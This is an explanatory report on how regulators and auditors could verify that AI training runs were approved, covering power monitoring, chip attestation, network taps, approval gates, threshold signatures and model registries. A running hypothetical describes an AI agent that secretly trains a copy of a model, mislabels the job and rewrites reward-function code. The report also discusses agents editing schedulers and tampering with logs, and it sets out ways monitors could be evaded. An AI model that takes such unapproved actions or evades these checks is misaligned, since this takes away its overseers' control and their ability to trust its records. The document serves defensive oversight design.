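In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the last of these signs by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 AI chip and recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small model. The detection software learned only from permitted work, when the chip was either idle or doing *inference* (using a trained model to produce answers). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had mixed in with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

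The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

The method also requires that the sample used to set the alarm threshold contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that sample, in five-second stretches, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden run altogether. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have had no sign of a fault.

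One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, and power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid 13% of runs for a whole day, but in a small test on real hardware it took 93% more computing to train the model equally well.

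A building's electricity meter can't distinguish training from other work with the same rhythm, such as processing requests in bulk. An operator might also smooth out the rhythm with a large battery. The more basic difficulty for an approval rule is that AI developers train models all the time, so the meter would also detect approved runs, and it couldn't identify which run it had detected. Metering would be most useful in a building where the developer has declared no training, so a regulator could require developers to confine training to certain buildings.

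### What chips can attest

An *attestation* is a signed statement by hardware or software about what a machine is running or has run. Attestation by AI chips would rely on *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might also prevent the developer from deleting or skipping certificates. A verifier could then compare each certificate with the approvals.

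This would be the most direct evidence of what ran, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and everyone with physical access to it. Security technologies of this kind have a poor record so far. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

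Many chips also offer a *secure enclave*, a protected area where an agreed program works on encrypted data that outsiders can't read. The developer and the verifier both read the program beforehand, and the hardware signs the result. An enclave could confirm that a run's configuration matched an approval without revealing the reward function. The technology has the same weaknesses as other chip security, but Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, to run confidential safety tests. However, an enclave can attest only to work done inside it, and an agent could train a model outside it unless the chips were restricted to enclave work.

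*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would monitor an AI chip using a separate *guarantee processor* sealed in the same secure case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this processor could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. The processor could also prevent the chip from running without a licence.

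Rival states would have to trust both the design and the factory. They could develop the processor together and justify every design choice to each other. Or each side could build its own version, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting inspectors and cameras in the factories and closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, these examinations would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 bad devices the chance falls to about 10%, and an attacker might need only one bad device to steal a model.

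FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie expect that developers could improvise early versions from existing parts, but that most commercial security hardware wouldn't be good enough for rival states. Chips already in data centres would lack the device, so states would have to register and monitor them another way.

### Recording the traffic

A *network tap* copies the data that passes through a cable. Taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its exchange's traffic.

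*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier would receive timed hashes of everything that went in or out, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This tap can't record traffic between chips inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning advanced hardware, some of which is proprietary.

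Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a middle option. The developer would divide its chips into *pods* of a few hundred, and each pod's connection to everything outside it would be tapped. Each side would trust only its own computers, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A splitter made of fused glass fibres would send the same light signal to both sides. It contains no electronics, so either side can check it for tampering under a microscope.

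Both sides would still have to guard the cables and keep data from leaving the pod by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya calls the plan a working draft. Most of the parts exist, but engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work at the speeds of the links between AI chips.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a method that also doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. The method tests how well permitted work predicts the data leaving the machines. The better the prediction, the less information someone could smuggle out from a secret run, but the run itself could still take place.

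### Examining the evidence

Someone then has to examine the recorded traffic, which may contain model weights and customers' private messages. Cankaya proposes doing this in a sealed room at the developer's own site. At least three small computer clusters would examine the same files, including one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Only a short verdict could leave the room, provided all the clusters agreed. A machine rigged to disagree could still leak one bit of information each time, so the parties would have to limit the number of failures allowed.

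*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a data centre that several states have verified together and that can run private computations. States would have only a few such facilities to secure, but developers might have to send sensitive files to them. With Cankaya's rooms, the files stay on site, but every monitored data centre needs its own room. Both ideas still need a lot of engineering.

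### The agent's secret run in Cankaya's design

In the running example, an agent used chips set aside for small experiments to train a different copy of the model without asking anyone. Suppose those chips form one pod of 256. Under Cankaya's design, the evidence would accumulate like this:

1. At 01:00 on Thursday, the agent loads an old checkpoint and some training data into the pod. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it.
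2. The hashes go to both the developer and the verifier, who each record when they arrived. The developer recalculates them to make sure the tap has sent out nothing else.
3. The developer stores the traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each part of it was for. The agent has labelled its job "model testing", and the developer's software copies the label.
4. At 07:00, a new checkpoint leaves the pod. The tap hashes that too.
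5. Three weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including several from 07:00. The developer has to bring the original data to the sealed room.
6. The computers in the room check the data against the hashes and rerun the job in the manifest. Testing a model doesn't produce a new checkpoint, so the rerun fails to explain the traffic. The room releases the hashes of the suspicious data.

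If the developer had lost the data, it would have failed the check outright. If the agent had kept its new model inside the pod and used it there, no checkpoint would have crossed the tap at 07:00. But the new model's answers would have crossed the tap, and a rerun with the declared model would have produced different answers.

As with reruns of training segments, the verifier has to pick the right hashes. If the secret run accounts for one hash in 2,000, a random sample of 300 has a 14% chance of including any part of it. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance, however large the data centre is.

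The verifier now knows that something other than model testing took place, and an investigation could establish that it was training. The traffic doesn't show whether a manager approved it. To find out, the verifier has to search the decision log for an approval that names this configuration and predates 01:00 on Thursday.

If the manifest had correctly described the job as training, with the right checkpoint and data, the rerun would match and the room's computers would report no problem, even though nobody had approved the run. A regulator could close this gap by requiring every training job in the manifest to include the hash of its approval, and having the room's computers check it against the log. The verifier would also need to know whether an AI system designed the change, because the red line applies only to work by AI systems. A run planned by an engineer could produce identical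 traffic, so it might be simpler to require approval for all training.

### Three estimates of what is possible

Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Cankaya each describe a whole system, but with different aims.

| Design | Main methods | Time and feasibility | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Six layers: chip security, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, intelligence work | Methods that rely on people could start soon; a developer could probably evade the technical ones until research advances | Designed for thousands of chips working for months |
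| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Special devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility | Rules on data-centre computing: not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort | Needs large investments and states' cooperation |
| Cankaya, 2026 | Tapped pods and random checks in sealed rooms | Aims for installation in weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally under 1% | Doesn't cover undeclared data centres; training is harder than inference |

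Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a target for installing the system and excludes the time needed to finish inventing it. Harack and colleagues base their estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, and better algorithms may soon achieve much more with the same chips. Those assumptions suit an approval rule better than a minimum of thousands of chips does, because one small unapproved run can break the rule.

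Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' design rely on employees who know about a violation, and the researchers warn that automation could leave fewer such employees. The problem is worse in the example because the agent had no human accomplices, so nobody could have reported its run or accidentally revealed it in an interview.

Training is also the hardest thing to verify with Cankaya's design. A large run spreads over far more chips than one pod contains, and the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over very fast links. The verifier would need to tap those links or draw a boundary around the whole cluster. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, adds that rerunning ordinary large-scale training from one checkpoint to the next could occupy the entire data centre. Newer methods let separate groups of chips train for longer before they exchange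 results, so the article speculates that a verifier could rerun one group's work at a time. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until the methods for verifying training are ready.

### Deciding what a flagged job was

A failed check doesn't show whether the developer cheated. Cankaya lists deliberate cheating, a random memory error and a mistake by the checking software as possible causes of a mismatch. If the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the developer can blame real violations on faults. Cankaya recommends finding the common false alarms in advance and agreeing on how to investigate the rest, but doesn't design the investigation.

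A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online version of the paper, called this the least-specified part of the proposal. Cankaya's design may use AI to judge what a job was for, and that AI will sometimes be wrong. The reader argued that a cheating developer could keep its violations rare enough to pass for such errors. If the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and one in 1,000 gives a false alarm, it must investigate ten false alarms a day. After a month of this, it may investigate new alarms less carefully.

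This criticism has less force for an approval rule than for a ban on particular uses of AI. The checking software would only have to establish whether a job was training and had a matching approval, not whether it was harmful. Another reader, replying to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argued that early monitoring needs only to raise a warning, and that sorting jobs into types should be its main method. Baker and colleagues consider such sorting too coarse to be more than a supplement. But if a data centre declared to be doing no training turns out to be training a model, that is enough reason to ask for the approval.

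A third reader objected that Cankaya considers only human cheats. Random checks deter people who fear being caught, but an AI agent may not care about being caught. The verifier would then have to find the run before the agent could use the new model, and a check three weeks later might be too late. An honest developer would want to find the run just as urgently, so it would have its own reason to install the monitoring and check the results every day.

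### Small runs and undeclared sites

Compute accounting works best for runs larger than its margin of error. Baker and colleagues say their methods might verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it, such as the red line. Chip certificates and network taps might catch smaller runs because they record individual jobs, while power sensors and estimates of total work probably wouldn't.

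If a regulator exempted small runs, an agent could chain several together, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint. The verifier could use checkpoint hashes to connect related runs and add them up.

None of this monitoring helps with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed with a reader that this problem is very important, but left it out of the design because the solutions seem more political than technical. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This could reveal if thousands of chips were diverted, but a few hundred might escape notice, especially among those sold before tracking began. Aarne and Petrie also expect small unregistered stocks to remain, but don't think these would prevent control of the most powerful models.

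Training across several declared sites is easier to deal with. If every site has taps, the verifier can check that data leaving one site arrives at another with the same hash. If the hash never appears at a second site, the data may have gone to undeclared chips.

### When training looks like inference

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that verifiers could check, now or soon, how chips are divided between training and inference. Reinforcement learning makes this division less informative, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and only the adjustment of its weights is training. A developer can run these two stages on different chips or in different buildings. A verifier might then find a large amount of declared inference in one place and a short burst of training in another, with nothing in the power readings to connect them.

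Kimpson's software caught short bursts of training mixed with inference, but the tests used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights. They didn't include reinforcement learning spread over thousands of chips. Network taps might reveal the link between generating attempts and adjusting the weights, because the attempts and their scores have to travel to the chips that make the adjustments.

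Self-improvement steps that involve no training are even harder for chip monitoring to detect. If an agent spent a month on declared chips rewriting its own tools, the power readings would look normal, and the developer could account for every chip-hour as ordinary use of an approved model.

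## Could training be blocked until people approve it?

Data-centre monitoring finds an unapproved run only after it has started. An *approval gate*, a technical lock that stops a step from running until the required people release it, would prevent the run from starting. It would also give a verifier evidence that a decision log can't provide. A log looks normal even when a run is missing from it, but if chips can't train without a release code, every run that took place must have had one.

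That reasoning holds only if the gate covers every chip and nobody can bypass it. The United States has been trying to meet similar conditions for its nuclear weapons since the early 1960s.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960, American inspectors at an airfield in Germany found a German pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

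President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the motives were fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one.

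The lock, called a *permissive action link* or PAL, is a coded switch that interrupts the circuits needed to arm a weapon. In an early design, the switch sat deep inside the weapon, with a cable leading to a connector that the crew could reach. To unlock the weapon, the crew has to enter a code that somebody else holds. The order to use the weapon is a separate message, with its own codes to prove that it is genuine.

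The first PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later types took six or twelve digits and limited the number of wrong attempts. If a lock allowed five attempts at a six-digit code, a thief would have a five-in-a-million chance of guessing it. The most advanced types disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and it then has to go back to the factory. Tampering has the same effect, because the designers realized early on that a thief might bypass the lock instead of guessing the code.

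Installing PALs took much longer than Kennedy's decision. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PAL, and finishing the installation took two more years. Until then, an armed weapon was not proof that someone had sent the code.

American warheads also need a signal that shows human intent. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a person must enter this signal, and the weapon can't store it. The signal protects against accidents more than theft, but an approval gate needs the same separation, because a release code can't ensure human approval if the AI agent can find it on the developer's servers.

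### Two people and two crews

The *two-person rule* forbids anyone from working alone on a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force also requires both people to know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". A second person who couldn't follow the work could only witness it, and the same is true of a second person who signs off on a reward function without understanding it.

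In missile launch centres, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Two people in one centre could still conspire. As a further safeguard, the launch command has to come from two separate control centres after a crew has unlocked a missile, according to the military's reply to Congress about launch codes, quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020).

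Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule covers decisions based on a finished system's output, not changes to the system. It also doesn't require the software to block action until both people have confirmed, so an official might still be able to act after one check, though doing so would break the law.

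### The dispute over eight zeros

Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintains that the code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000 until 1977 and that the crews knew it. But the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair's evidence is fairly strong. A 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. Such a step first appears in the manual of March 1978. The switch setting alone wouldn't prove that the zeros unlocked anything, since a crew might have dialled in a real code before launch.

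Blair also quotes the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force. The history describes a plan to end each launch centre's ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC [launch control centre]". So even if the code wasn't all zeros, the crews had it in the room with them. HuffPost points out that a launch still required much more than this code, including two keys and verified orders.

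Blair wrote in a 2004 essay that the Air Force made the choice because it worried more about delays to an ordered launch than about an unauthorized one. An AI developer would be tempted to leave the approval code with the night shift for a similar reason. If 4,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, waiting overnight for a signature could cost nearly $100,000.

The 1977 change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by letting one of the two crew members sleep on duty, so it needed a technical lock to replace the second person's check. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, so a verifier who relied on the two-person rule as written would have been misled for years.

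### The missing check at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without authorization. It was supposed to carry two racks of six missiles each, all with their warheads removed. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff replaced one of the racks in the movement plan with another but didn't update the documents that crews used for daily work. The crews therefore collected a rack whose warheads nobody had removed.

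Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, but none did so properly: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles, the ground crew chief and the aircrew. The last check failed because an officer inspected only the harmless one of the two racks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The aircraft landed at 11:23 a.m., and staff at Barksdale identified the warheads after 8:37 p.m. the same day, according to a U.S. Air Force timeline. By then the error had gone unnoticed for 36 hours, according to a Washington Post account quoted by the Center for Public Integrity.

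The four groups' errors weren't independent, because all four believed that the missiles were harmless and had worked for years under gradually loosening rules. If each group had independently missed one error in ten, all four would have failed together only once in 10,000 times. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before anything else happened, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer during it. A single sheet of paper had replaced the signs and orange cones around harmless missiles. The base had also stopped requiring each crew to check serial numbers and sign for the weapons. The checklist told crews to "verify" the payload, which some didn't take to mean looking at it.

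The Defense Science Board found that inspections had failed to detect these changes. Minot is probably a better guide to AI training than missile launch is, because moving missiles was routine work, as starting a training run would be at a company that starts fifty a day. A launch order would get everyone's full attention, since nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile in war from one of these centres.

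Minot also shows that a lock prevents only the action it controls. A PAL can stop someone from arming a warhead but not from loading it onto an aircraft. Likewise, a gate on training wouldn't stop an agent from copying a model's weights to chips that have no gate.

### A gate on the developer's chips

The simplest gate for AI would be in the *scheduler*, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The scheduler would block any training job unless the required people had signed the hash of its configuration. In the running example, the agent rewrites two lines of the reward function on Tuesday evening. The hash no longer matches the one the manager signed, so Wednesday's run doesn't start. With only a log, the verifier might not discover the mismatch until months later.

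Software gates can fail without anyone noticing. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that writes software and revises its own rules, with human approval for each revision. Some of the system's automatic gates failed this way, and the recurring causes were inputs with more than one item, stray spaces, and line endings that differ between operating systems. The paper recommends using a tester who did not write the checks. It also found that human effort did not fall by itself over time.

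A verifier could apply this advice by submitting jobs that the gate should block. One might have no signature, another might have an expired one, and a third might combine two runs in one request with a signature for only the first. If 300 ordinary unsigned jobs all fail to start, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the gate lets through fewer than one in 100 such jobs. This result is little evidence of how the gate handles odd inputs like the ones that caused the silent failures, so the verifier should test those deliberately.

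### Splitting the release key

If one manager holds the release key, a single bribe or stolen password is enough to unblock training. A *threshold signature* splits the key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. The following toy version needs three of five people.

Suppose the secret key is 7. The system hides it in a curve, 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each holder the curve's height at one point. For example, the holder at point 1 gets 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. It takes three points to determine a curve of this type, since infinitely many pass through any two. Suppose also that the hash of the training configuration is 50 and that a valid signature is the key times the hash, 7 × 50 = 350. Each holder multiplies their share by 50 and sends in only the result.

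| Point | Holder | Share | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | 12 | 600 |
| 2 | Developer's head of safety | 23 | 1,150 |
| 3 | Outside auditor | 40 | 2,000 |
| 4 | Regulator | 63 | 3,150 |
| 5 | Neutral institute | 92 | 4,600 |

If the first three sign, the system combines their results using multipliers that depend only on which points took part:

3 × 600 − 3 × 1,150 + 2,000 = 350

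The signature is valid, even though nobody revealed a share or reassembled the key. If the agent changes the file and its hash becomes 61, the valid signature becomes 7 × 61 = 427, so the gate will reject 350. In this toy version, anyone could find the key by dividing 350 by 50. Real schemes use very large numbers and operations that nobody can feasibly reverse, and the gate checks the result with a public key. The holders can also create the shares jointly, so that no single person ever knows the whole key.

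The head of safety, auditor and regulator would get the same result:

6 × 1,150 − 8 × 2,000 + 3 × 3,150 = 350

A verifier can therefore tell that three holders signed, but not which three. The log has to keep each holder's partial signature, or a separate ordinary signature from each holder, to show who approved the run.

Who holds the shares matters as much as how many are required. If the developer holds two of the five, it needs only one of the three outsiders and can keep asking until one agrees. If it held only one share, it would need two outsiders. The regulator can't block a run alone in either case, because the other four shares are enough without it. If the law is meant to give the regulator a veto, the gate must also require the regulator's own signature.

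### Chips that need a licence

A scheduler is ordinary software, which a developer can replace. A gate built into the chip would be stronger. The chip would stop working, or slow down, unless it regularly received a signed licence. The guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie propose could enforce this. It would send the key holders a fresh random number, which the licence would have to include, so nobody could reuse an old licence.

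The approved run in the earlier compute account used 4,000 chips for 120 hours. If each licence lasted 24 hours, the run would need five rounds of licences. A regulator that became worried on the second day could decline to renew, and the run would stop with at least 60% of the work undone. The regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer to obey a stop command. But an outage at the regulator would also stop the run, so there would be pressure for longer licences. A month-long licence would give the regulator almost no control over a five-day run.

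A licence that must be renewed is more useful for training than a single unlocking code. Once a crew has fired a weapon, there is nothing left to approve, but a training run can last for weeks while engineers change its settings, so each renewal is a chance to check that the run is still the one people approved. A licence that only grants computing time doesn't show that anyone approved the run's reward function. To show that, the licence must include the hash of the approved configuration, and the chip must be able to attest that it is running that configuration.

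### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposal

The most complete published plan for gating AI research comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes an AI system that does research in a closed environment and can act outside it only through a single *gateway*. The gateway is ordinary digital infrastructure, not an AI model. It permits only operations approved in advance, can stop any action immediately, and records everything the AI does, with a copy kept outside the company.

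Before each project, human researchers would sort the expected actions into tiers by risk. Routine work could proceed without waiting for approval. Actions that are harder to reverse, including changes to the process that trains the next model or to the tests used to evaluate it, would need a written case and human sign-off. Creating or promoting a successor model would always need human sign-off.

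In the running example, the new reward function changes how the successor learns, so the agent would have to make a written case for it. The gateway would block the two rewritten lines, because the design is meant to prevent an AI from proposing one action and running another. It would also block the agent's secret run on the chips meant for small experiments, if the agent could reach those chips only through the gateway.

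The tiers would cut the approvers' workload. Of the 10,000 changes a day in the earlier example, suppose 1% are not routine and each takes an hour to review. Reviewing them would take 100 hours a day, which is work for 17 people instead of 417. But as with any exemption for routine work, a verifier would first have to check that the changes were sorted correctly. If a researcher put a dangerous kind of edit in the routine tier, the gateway would let it through every time, and the records would show full compliance.

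Automatic monitors could freeze a training run, and only a human on an external review panel could release it. For a verifier, this is the strongest part of the plan, because the evidence of the release comes from someone outside the company. The same panel could hold a share of the key for successor models.

Ginns and colleagues analysed how the structure would handle five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. It would have stopped three before they took effect. That is encouraging, but nobody has yet built the gateway and let a capable AI try to escape it.

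### What a release proves

A valid release shows that enough key holders used their keys. Like any digital signature, it doesn't show that they read anything, or that a person rather than a program signed.

Adding signers helps only if most of them are careful. Suppose each of the five holders has a 10% chance of signing a request without reading it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three would do so is about 0.9%. If each holder's chance is 60%, the chance that at least three would do so rises to 68%, which is worse than the 60% for a single approver with the same habits. The checks at Minot weren't independent, and key holders who each assume that the others have read the file would do worse than these figures suggest.

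Careful signing by three people would also raise the number of reviewers needed for training runs from the earlier estimate of 34 to 100. A company that provides only 34 is in effect accepting that most signatures will be nominal.

Choosing signers from different organizations reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping every proposed update separate from the active system until someone has assessed it, but warns that using a different verifier doesn't guarantee independence. Five signers are still relying on one source if they all read the same summary written by the agent requesting the run.

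### Who can remove the lock

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures that "prevent or delay unauthorized use". Delay is valuable when soldiers are searching for a stolen weapon. It is less valuable against an AI developer, which owns its chips, keeps them in its own building and employs engineers who can study a lock for years.

The two locks also have to stop different people. The American government wanted PALs because it feared that allies, or its own officers, might use its weapons. Under an approval rule, the developer owns the lock and may itself try to get past it. Its administrators could add an exception to the scheduler, or move the chips to a cluster that doesn't use it. An AI agent might do the same if it has permission to edit the scheduler's code, as it quite possibly would at a company where AI writes most of the code.

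*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends keeping final approval, the highest-level permissions and the power to restore earlier versions where the AI being revised can't modify them. The paper infers this from known cases of tampering and adds that the boundary still needs testing in use. The developer should also require approval for any change to the gate, ideally from the outside key holders.

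An outside verifier could check chips' usage records as well as running tests. If each licensed chip keeps a sealed tally of its working hours and the licences it has accepted, the verifier can compare the tally with the licences the key holders issued. A chip that has worked for 600 hours on licences covering only 480 has bypassed the lock somehow, even if every signature in the developer's log is genuine.

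## What could an audit of models used inside a company find?

An auditor who learns that some chips ran longer than their licences allowed still has to find out which model the chips trained and who has been using it. Product launches reveal little about this, because most self-improvement happens during *internal deployment*, a company's own use of a model, often to build the next one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

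Including internal models can also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate once it included the latest internal models.

### What a model registry would hold

A *model registry* is a developer's inventory of its models and checkpoints, with their origin, uses, permissions and approvals. These are three entries from an invented one:

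| Checkpoint | Parent | Users | Permissions | Projects | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-40 | K-31 | Research staff and 3,000 agents | Write code, start small experiments | Wrote the reward function for K-52 | No. 1187 |
| K-52 | K-40 | Six safety testers | Test machines only | None yet | No. 1204 |
| K-53 | K-52 | Nobody | None | None; abandoned after a failed test | No. 1210 |

An auditor can use the projects column to identify which runs the approval rule covers, which chip monitoring can't show. Here the registry shows that K-40 wrote the reward function used to train K-52, so K-52 came from a self-improvement step and needed approval.

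A model can have more than one parent. If K-52 also learned from answers written by an older model, its entry should list that model too, since K-52 may have picked up the older model's faults.

The list of users has to include agents and contractors, along with the safeguards that apply to each group. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. A registry that listed safeguards by user group might have exposed this gap much sooner.

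A long training run can save 10,000 checkpoints, so requiring a separate form for each would be impractical. One entry per run, with a single root hash for all its checkpoints, would be enough, provided that any checkpoint somebody uses or trains further gets its own entry.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Banks have kept similar inventories for years. In banking, a model is usually a formula that estimates something such as a borrower's chance of default. In 2011 guidance (SR 11-7), American supervisors told banks to keep information on models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry was supposed to cover the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of its independent checks. Including unfinished and retired models is a good rule for AI developers too, because an agent can start a new run from either.

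The current American guidance is a weaker precedent. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

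Banking agencies plan to ask for information about the kinds of AI their guidance leaves out, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). CRA, a consultancy, still expects banks to update their model inventories, so the practice will probably survive. But a legislator who wants AI developers to keep a registry can't simply copy the banking rules, because they are no longer binding and don't cover these kinds of AI.

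### Comparing the registry with other records

Before an audit begins, the developer should give the auditor a hash of the registry. Otherwise, staff could add missing entries once they saw what the auditor was looking for.

The auditor can then compare the registry with the files in storage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 400 registered copies should fill 800 terabytes. If storage holds 846 terabytes of model files, there may be as many as 23 unregistered copies. Some of the excess may be harmless duplicates, which the auditor can recognize by their hashes.

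Small files are harder to account for. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training an add-on without changing the main weights. If an add-on is 500 megabytes, 4,000 of them fit in the space of one full copy of the model. The auditor would have to search for add-ons by file type, but an agent could disguise the type. Agents can also delete files, so the auditor needs the storage system's record of deletions and any backups.

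An auditor can use computing bills to check whether the registered runs account for the chip time the developer paid for. If the developer rents its chips, the invoice is better evidence than the developer's own job records because another company issues it. A developer that owns its data centres has no such invoice, so the auditor would have to rely on the kinds of chip monitoring described earlier.

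Access logs show which accounts loaded which checkpoint, and when. The registry above allows only six safety testers to use K-52. If the log shows that a coding agent loaded K-52 on Friday, the model was used without permission, even if its training was approved.

The agents under investigation may be able to tamper with these logs. *Updates*, the publications list of the evaluator METR, includes an October 2026 warning that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR recommends protecting the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure. The auditor should prefer logs that agents can't edit and compare them with records from another system.

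Code history is the best place to look for improvements that involve no training, such as an agent's changes to its own tools. But if an agent works through an engineer's account, the history records its changes under the engineer's name. The auditor could then mistake an AI-designed change for a human one and conclude that it needed no approval.

### Tracing in both directions

Financial auditors check each recorded sale against delivery notes to find invented sales, and each delivery note against recorded sales to find omitted ones. An auditor of AI approvals can likewise check each approval against the company's models, and each model against the approvals.

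Tracing a model back to its approval can show that the approval is missing, came too late or covered a different version of a file, but it can't find models that the developer left out of the registry. Tracing an approval forward to the resulting model can find some of those. If a manager approved a run in March and the registry contains no model from it, somebody has to explain whether the run was cancelled or the team deleted or hid the result. Forward tracing can also show that a team used one approval for two runs.

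Both methods miss any run that has neither an approval nor a registry entry. To find such a run, the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as a file or the hours a chip was in use.

| What happened | Registry entry | Approval | File in storage | What would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer launched an agent's planned run without waiting for the manager | Yes | No | Yes | Tracing the model back |
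| A team deleted an approved model that had cheated in tests, and never registered it | No | Yes | No | Tracing the approval forward |
| An agent trained a copy of the model on chips meant for experiments | No | No | Yes | Comparing storage with the registry |
| An agent did the same, then deleted the copy after using it | No | No | No | Computing bills, access logs |
| An agent rewrote its own tools | No | No | No new model | Code history |

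Software can compare every hash in the registry with every hash in the decision log, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. For questions that need judgment, such as whether an agent designed the change or whether a vague approval covered it, people have to examine a sample of models. If eight of 400 registered models have a problem that only a person would notice, a random sample of 60 has a 73% chance of including at least one.

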